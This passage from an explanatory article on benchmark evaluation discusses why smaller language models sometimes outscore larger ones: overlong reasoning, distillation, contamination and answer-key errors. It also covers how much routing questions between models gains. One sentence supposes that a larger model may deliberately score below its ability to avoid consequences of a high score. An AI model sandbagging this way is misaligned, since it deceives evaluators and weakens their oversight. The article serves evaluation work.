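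Claude Opus 4 was right nearly 100% of the time with little or no reasoning but 85–90% of the time with long reasoning. Its written reasoning often returned to the irrelevant statements, as if it had to use everything in the prompt. When the irrelevant material was Python code, its accuracy fell to about 80%.

The researchers asked for different amounts of reasoning, which can show whether longer reasoning causes more mistakes. They also sampled five answers per question without setting a length and ranked them from shortest to longest. With five distractions, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% on the shortest answers to 30% on the longest, but it did not fall like this when the researchers set the amount of reasoning. R1 may have written more because its reasoning had already gone wrong. The evidence that longer reasoning causes mistakes on this task is therefore better for Opus 4 than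 for R1.

Whether longer reasoning lowers accuracy depends on the model and the task. OpenAI's o3 had stable accuracy on the probability version when researchers set its reasoning level, and it improved with more reasoning on the Python version. On ordinary arithmetic benchmarks, models stayed accurate however long they reasoned. Accuracy also declined little on tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, so the errors that increase with model size seem to be a different problem from those that increase with longer reasoning.

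The study tested 2025 models and didn't compare models of different sizes. It does suggest a check for cases where a larger model that reasons at length loses to a smaller one that answers directly. If evaluators reduce the larger model's reasoning and the reversal disappears, size wasn't the cause.

### Differences in training

A smaller model can also outperform a larger one because its training covered the task better. Developers may train it on specialised data or on a stronger model's outputs, which is called distillation. In the ADeLe study, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek R1 answered slightly more questions correctly than the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

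Changes in training may also make a newer model worse at particular skills. Tian and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo scored six points higher than the newer GPT-4o on writing database queries and nine points higher on processing files, although GPT-4o did better on several other coding skills. OpenAI hasn't disclosed either model's size, so this comparison isn't evidence about the effect of size.

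If small models beat large ones on the same items in only one model family, the cause is more likely to be that family's training than model size.

Contamination can also give the smaller model an advantage, though a less useful one. If the test questions and their answers were in its training data, it may have memorised them. Errors in the answer key help to detect this, because a model that has learned the key will reproduce them. Land and Bikel found an example in Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a reward model (one that scores other models' answers). It agreed with the key on 78% of the preference items their test flagged, compared with 38% for other reward models. Most of these items offer only two choices, so random guessing would match the key about half the time.

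That result could reflect contamination, since Skywork's training data included 40 million comparisons from public sources, some of which may overlap with the benchmarks. The model could instead have learned the same faulty labelling rules from similar data. Evaluators can test for memorisation by changing the numbers or details in an item so that the answer changes. A model that has the skill should still solve the new version, while one that memorised the original answer will tend to repeat it.

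Finally, a larger model may deliberately score below its ability, for example to avoid consequences it has learned to associate with a high score.

### What each cause means in practice

The cause determines whether the item should stay in the benchmark and whether anyone should prefer the smaller model:

| Cause | For the benchmark | For choosing a model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or ambiguous key | Correct or remove the item and rescore every model | Ignore the reversal |
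| Cut-off, unreadable or refused answer | Fix the limit or the scoring, and report refusals separately | Count it only if users would face the same problem |
| Inverse scaling | Keep the item but report the skill separately | Try a clearer prompt, then consider the smaller model |
| Too much reasoning | Report results at several reasoning levels | Reduce the larger model's reasoning |
| Specialised training or distillation | Keep the item | Use the smaller model for that kind of task |
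| Contamination | Replace the item with a new one | Ignore the success |

Items with inverse scaling don't fit well in a difficulty tier, because they are easier for some weak models than for stronger ones. The U-shaped results show that their place can also change as models improve, so evaluators should retest them with each new generation.

### How much can routing gain?

If different models solve different items, users could send each question to the model most likely to answer it correctly. A program that does this is called a router. Researchers often compare routers with an oracle, a perfect router that always picks a model that answers the question correctly if such a model exists.

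Lee ran 14 recent models twice on 294 questions, which covered seven kinds of task in English, Korean and Hindi. To reduce the effect of luck, an answer counted only if the model was right both times. There were 29 questions that the best single model missed and another model solved:

| How to choose the model | Questions gained, out of 29 |
|---|---|
| One fixed model for each kind of task | 21 |
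| One fixed model for each kind of task in each language | 23 |
| A perfect choice for every question | 29 |

Most of the possible gain therefore didn't require a router that examines individual questions. Lee's preferred table of fixed choices, which also accounts for cost, led to 262 correct answers for $3.33, compared with 245 for $7.69 from the best single model.

These gains are probably too high, because Lee chose the models and measured the gains on the same questions, with only 42 for each kind of task. If 14 equally good models each had an independent 85% chance of answering each question correctly, the best would beat the average by three to four questions per task through luck alone. Real models tend to miss the same questions, which leaves less room for luck, but the table still needs to be tested on new questions. Each kind of task also came from a single source, so the models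 might do best on particular datasets instead of particular skills.

*Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb, 2026) did test routers on separate questions, using eight small open models and four benchmarks. A perfect router would have beaten the best single model by 9.7 to 30.7 points. The best practical router gained only 1.4 to 2.6 points, and after adjusting for the number of methods tried, the researchers could not rule out a gain of zero.

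Guessing may explain much of the difference on multiple-choice questions. If eight models guess independently among four options, at least one will be right 90% of the time. The perfect router scored 91.3% on MMLU, so that score alone is weak evidence that the models know different things. Guessing matters much less on GSM8K's arithmetic problems, which have no answer options. The gap there was still 20 points, but the best practical router gained only 1.5 points.

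Larger comparisons also find that routing individual questions is difficult. *The Routing Plateau* tested 21 methods on five benchmarks and found that very different designs reached about the same accuracy. According to Lee, the best still trailed a perfect router by 10 to 30 points, and the hardest 11–35% of questions accounted for 70–91% of the gap. More training data, larger text encoders and fuller training together added only about 1.2 points on average. The routers learned which models are generally good but were poor at predicting which would solve a particular hard question. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) compared routers across 33 models and 21 datasets and found that several recent ones, including commercial routers, did not reliably beat a simple baseline.

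Users with a few distinct kinds of task can start by picking one model for each kind, using one set of their own questions to choose and another to test the choice. A more complex router is worth using only if it beats these fixed choices on new questions, after counting its cost. *The Routing Plateau* suggests that routing may work better when it is based on part of a model's attempt, though users then pay for some discarded work.
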